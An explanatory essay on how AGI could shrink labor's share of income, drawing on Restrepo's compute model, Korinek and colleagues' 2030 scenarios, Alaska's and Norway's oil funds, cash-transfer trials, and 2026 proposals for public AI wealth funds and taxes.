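Computers end up doing bottleneck work even if people are good at it. If people alone maintained power lines, for example, the number of lines would stop growing while everything else expanded. Maintenance would become more and more expensive until it was worth using computers for it. People could still do some of this work alongside the machines, and some supplementary work might remain entirely theirs.

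Pay doesn't fall to zero, because compute has other uses. Suppose the compute needed to do an engineer's work for a day could otherwise produce $300 worth of goods. Hiring her frees that compute, so an employer will pay her up to $300 a day. Above that, the employer would use the compute instead. Her pay stays at $300 however rich the economy becomes.

Workers' share of income therefore shrinks. If all work is bottleneck work, and both people and machines are measured by the compute it would take to do their work,

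labor share = human work ÷ (human work + machine compute)

If people's work is equivalent to 10 units and machines supply another 10, workers receive half of all income. As machines supply more, workers' pay stays the same, but their share of income falls to 10 percent when machines supply 90 units and to 1 percent when they supply 990.

Automating most work could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers can perform about 10^21, which is equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match 8 billion brains, computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold. That would take about 16 years if capacity doubled every year, or 23 years with the higher estimate for the brain. The estimate for computers is from 2023, so a few of those years have already passed. Counting operations is also a crude comparison,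 since a computer may need far more or far fewer of them than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose 1 percent of workers, with the usual mix of skills, moved to a region without AI. They could produce as much there as the same share of workers did before AGI. If they were adding less than that to the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, and a competitive market would already have moved them. But Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if land or other resources are scarce, because the workers would have to compete with AI companies for them. Wages and rents together would still rise, but people who pay rent rather than collect it could be worse off. Some workers could also lose a lot even if total wages rose.

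If compute is scarce during the transition to this economy, companies automate each job gradually and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better software, they can automate an occupation's last task as soon as the software works, and its workers' pay drops at once. Restrepo thinks helping people share this risk is a central policy problem.

Two replies challenge his assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if computers can never do some essential physical task, workers can keep a fixed share of income forever. If 20 percent of spending always goes to such tasks, for instance, the labor share settles at 20 percent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will remain necessary to check what AI produces, because unverified output can do hidden damage. Either argument would change the result if right, but neither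 obstacle has to be permanent. Robots may improve, and models are already getting better at work that calls for judgment.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible US economies in 2030 but gives no estimate of how likely each one is. The Anthropic Institute published the working paper in September.

The economic model divides workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, who include managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, make up 62 percent of the total. AI affects only their tasks, either doing a task alone or helping a person do it. As AI takes over tasks, companies need fewer knowledge workers but more of everyone else, because cheaper building plans, for example, lead to more construction. Displaced knowledge workers look for jobs in the other group, but changing occupations takes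 time, so unemployment rises. Companies also want more computers and other capital, which raises the return to its owners.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of all tasks AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
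| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Knowledge workers' pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Labor's share of income starts at 60 percent, a conventional figure, though some other measures are lower. In the extreme scenario, workers' total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so the owners of capital receive the whole gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring knowledge workers' income would take about 9 percent of GDP, close to what Social Security and Medicare cost together. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off.

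The large raise for other workers depends on the model leaving out rapid progress in robotics. If robots could do much of the construction, the model's electricians and builders would get less than the 34 percent raise, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

The results also depend on how easily companies can add capital. In the extreme scenario, average pay ends up 30 percent higher than without AI if investors supply unlimited capital at the usual return, but 9 percent lower if capital is scarce. How knowledge workers lose out depends on how quickly their pay adjusts. If it adjusts immediately, it falls by 42 percent and few of them are unemployed. If it adjusts very slowly, it ends up slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of them have no job.

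The worst case for sharing the proceeds combines the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI has the abilities of the substantial scenario but displaces workers as readily as in the extreme one, and that capital is scarce. GDP then rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating knowledge workers takes 84 percent of the gain. In principle the gain still covers the compensation, but only if the government collects nearly all of it and wastes little.

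Economists who read an early draft disagreed about which scenarios were realistic, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understated what the data already show.

### What a tax could pay each adult

US output is over $30 trillion a year, and in the extreme scenario it reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices. These figures make it possible to estimate a yearly payment to each of roughly 270 million adults:

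payment = tax rate × income from capital ÷ number of adults

In the model, capital is worth 3.5 times a year's output and earns 6.5 percent after wear and tear. If annual output is $30 trillion, the owners of capital receive about $6.8 trillion a year. In the extreme scenario, there is much more capital and it earns 8.3 percent, so the owners receive about $15.2 trillion. The table shows what a new tax on this income could pay, on top of existing taxes and assuming nobody avoids it.

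| | Today's economy | Extreme scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent tax | $2,500 | $5,600 |
| 25 percent tax | $6,300 | $14,100 |

These payments would help many people, but they wouldn't replace a salary. Even in the extreme scenario, a 100 percent tax on capital income would raise only about $56,000 per adult, and hardly anyone would invest if the government took all the income. To pay each adult $60,000 with a 25 percent tax, capital income would have to be more than four times as high as in that scenario, which would take over nine more years of growth at the scenario's 2030 rate.

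The estimates are somewhat high because national accounts include the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes, which nobody receives in cash.

Who receives the payment matters as much as the tax rate. In the extreme scenario, the 25 percent tax raises about $3.8 trillion, close to what it would take to compensate knowledge workers as a group. But if every adult gets $14,100, an accountant who has lost an $80,000 job is still $65,900 worse off, while an electrician gets the payment as well as a large raise. Paying only people who lost work would compensate the accountant better, but officials would have to decide who lost a job because of AI and what to do about a graduate who never got a job.

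### Who pays, who receives and who can stop it

Taxes and payments are only some of the ways to share the proceeds.

| Method | Who pays | Who receives | What a government could take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Taxpayers | Everyone, or people who lost work | The next payment |
| Taxes on capital or AI use | Investors, or AI companies and their customers | Whoever the budget favors | The tax, or the programs it pays for |
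| Public investment fund | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | Citizens, through dividends or services | The payouts, and perhaps the fund |
| Individual capital accounts | The government, or companies that contribute shares | Each account holder | Future deposits, or the account if property rights fail |
| Free or public access to AI | The government or AI companies | Anyone with a device and a connection | Access, or the quality of the service |

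Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. If each adult owned a share of the country's compute and could rent it out, they would have an income that rose as the amount of compute grew, which free access to a chatbot alone wouldn't provide.

A fund or account that holds shares in AI companies is also a kind of insurance. If AI replaces many workers and the companies do well, the shares pay more when people need the money most. But if AI replaces many workers and competition keeps the companies' profits low, the shares may pay little. People would then gain mainly through lower prices, and a fund that owned a wide range of companies would be safer.

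### Cash and funds that already exist

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, typically between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have worked less, but residents also spent their dividends locally, which could have created jobs. The dividend is too small to show what people would do with an income they could live on.

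OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped fund, tested larger payments. Starting in late 2020, it randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month for comparison. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that people who got the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to work and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. They earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments, so they still came out ahead by most of the extra money. They used much of the time for leisure and didn't find noticeably better jobs. They had less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second.

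A common objection to cash payments is that people who receive them work less and so produce less. That would matter much less if machines did most of the work. The disappointing results on well-being matter more for the plan to automate first, because they suggest that money alone may not make people feel better for long. But the participants could still look for work, and they knew the payments would end. No trial has tested a permanent income in a place where hardly anyone can get a job.

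Norway shares its oil money through a fund that invests abroad and owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, the fund's expected return after inflation, though this is a guideline and not a law. That comes to about $9,000 per Norwegian, but the government doesn't send people checks. Most of the money pays for public services. Norway built up this wealth over decades by taxing oil profits at rates as high as 78 percent and by owning part of the industry. A country that started an AI fund after most people had lost their jobs wouldn't have decades to build it up.

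### The proposals of 2026

The largest proposal comes from Bernie Sanders, a US senator from Vermont. His June bill, described in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion based on share prices at the time, and paying out 5 percent a year would give each American about $1,030. Many fast-growing companies pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments.

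According to Fortune (2026), the bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. This would give companies a strong reason to stay below the limit. If a startup worth $10 billion had sales of $195 million, another $10 million in sales could cost its owners half of the company.

The bill would also give people some control over AI. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could try to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would choose the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* points to the danger of giving so few people so much influence. Sanders would reply that fewer than a dozen technology billionaires already have this power, and that nobody elected or confirmed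 them. But if a president won the commission's loyalty, one person would control both the regulators and half of the industry's shares.

President Trump also likes the idea of public ownership. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The government has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. But in June, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public a stake in AI companies.

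OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that it would include every citizen, even those who own no investments. The Decoder adds that OpenAI also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners, taxes on companies' AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay. The company did not settle how to finance the fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In August, the company announced grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop them, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

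In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, it wants to expand the investment accounts that the federal government now opens for newborns and eventually cover all working-age adults. Shares in AI companies could provide some of the money. At around 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance and support rules that slow the displacement of workers. If unemployment exceeded historical peaks, the government might need taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use to pay for a basic income or a public fund.

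Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that last case, in which people would depend most on redistribution. It says it is willing to pay its fair share, but it doesn't name a tax rate or offer a number of shares. Its proposal for accounts is more definite, but Anthropic admits that the accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. An account that starts with $1,000 and earns 6.5 percent a year would hold about $3,100 after 18 years.

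AI companies may have other reasons to like public ownership. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. Public ownership could make regulation harder. If a safety rule reduced the value of Sanders's fund by 10 percent, everyone's yearly check would fall by about $100, and voters might blame the rule.

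### When the profits are somewhere else

Governments can share only what they can collect, and a company may move its profits to a country with lower taxes. Higher taxes can still raise more revenue. If a country doubles its tax on profits from 20 to 40 percent, it collects less from that tax only if taxable profits fall by more than half. But the country could also lose future investment, along with the jobs and other tax revenue that come with it.

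In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that technology companies are very different from the industries that pay for funds like Norway's. Norway could tax oil heavily because the oil fields couldn't be moved. AI is only partly tied to one place. A company can't easily move a data center once it is running, but it can build the next one abroad, and it can copy a model to another country in a few hours. A one-time tax on existing shares is harder to escape because the companies have already grown. But founders may doubt that the tax will happen only once, and start their next companies elsewhere.

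Taxing sales to a country's own residents avoids much of this problem, because a company with American customers would owe the tax on those sales wherever it keeps its profits. Customers may pay part of the tax through higher prices, but many could still get back more than they pay if the money is divided equally among everyone, because rich people spend more and so would pay more of the tax.

Poorer countries have a harder problem. Suppose an American bank replaces a call center in Manila with AI from a company in California. The Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them. It can't tax the AI company's profits or the sale, because both the profits and the customer are in the United States. Sanders's fund would pay Americans, and Anthropic's detailed proposals cover only the United States, although it says the principles should apply globally. It cites an estimate that only 52 percent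 of the world's people have any social protection.

Norway's fund shows that a country doesn't need its own AI companies to own part of the industry, since it can buy shares in foreign ones. But Norway had oil money to invest. A government that struggles to pay for schools can't easily set aside billions for shares, so its people would probably depend on foreign aid or an international agreement to share the profits.

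### Payments and property

People who live on government payments may be unable to defend those payments once nobody needs their work. Shares held in their own names would be easier to defend. A government can end a payment by leaving it out of the next budget, but it would have to seize the shares. The owners could go to court, and wealthy investors would have a reason to support them, because a government that seizes small accounts might take larger ones next.

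A public fund doesn't guarantee that people will keep receiving its money. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the state's fund, but not the dividend paid to residents. A payment that goes to everyone has many defenders, and in 1999 more than 80 percent of Alaska's voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But when oil revenue later fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

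Governments can take individual accounts too, as Argentina did in 2008 when it moved the money in workers' private pension accounts into the state system. Property depends on courts and police to protect it, so it can't fully replace the power that people have when others need their work.

People can also lose their shares without the government doing anything. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply because they needed the money. A rule against selling would prevent this, but then people couldn't use their shares in an emergency. Someone who owned part of today's AI companies could also end up with very little if those companies were replaced by new ones, which is a good reason to hold shares in the whole economy.

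Each person's stake would also have to be large. A person would need $200,000 in shares that pay out 5 percent to receive $10,000 a year. Giving every American adult a stake that size would take $54 trillion, or about half of all the capital in the United States. Sanders's fund, the most ambitious of this year's proposals, would hold about an eighth of that amount.
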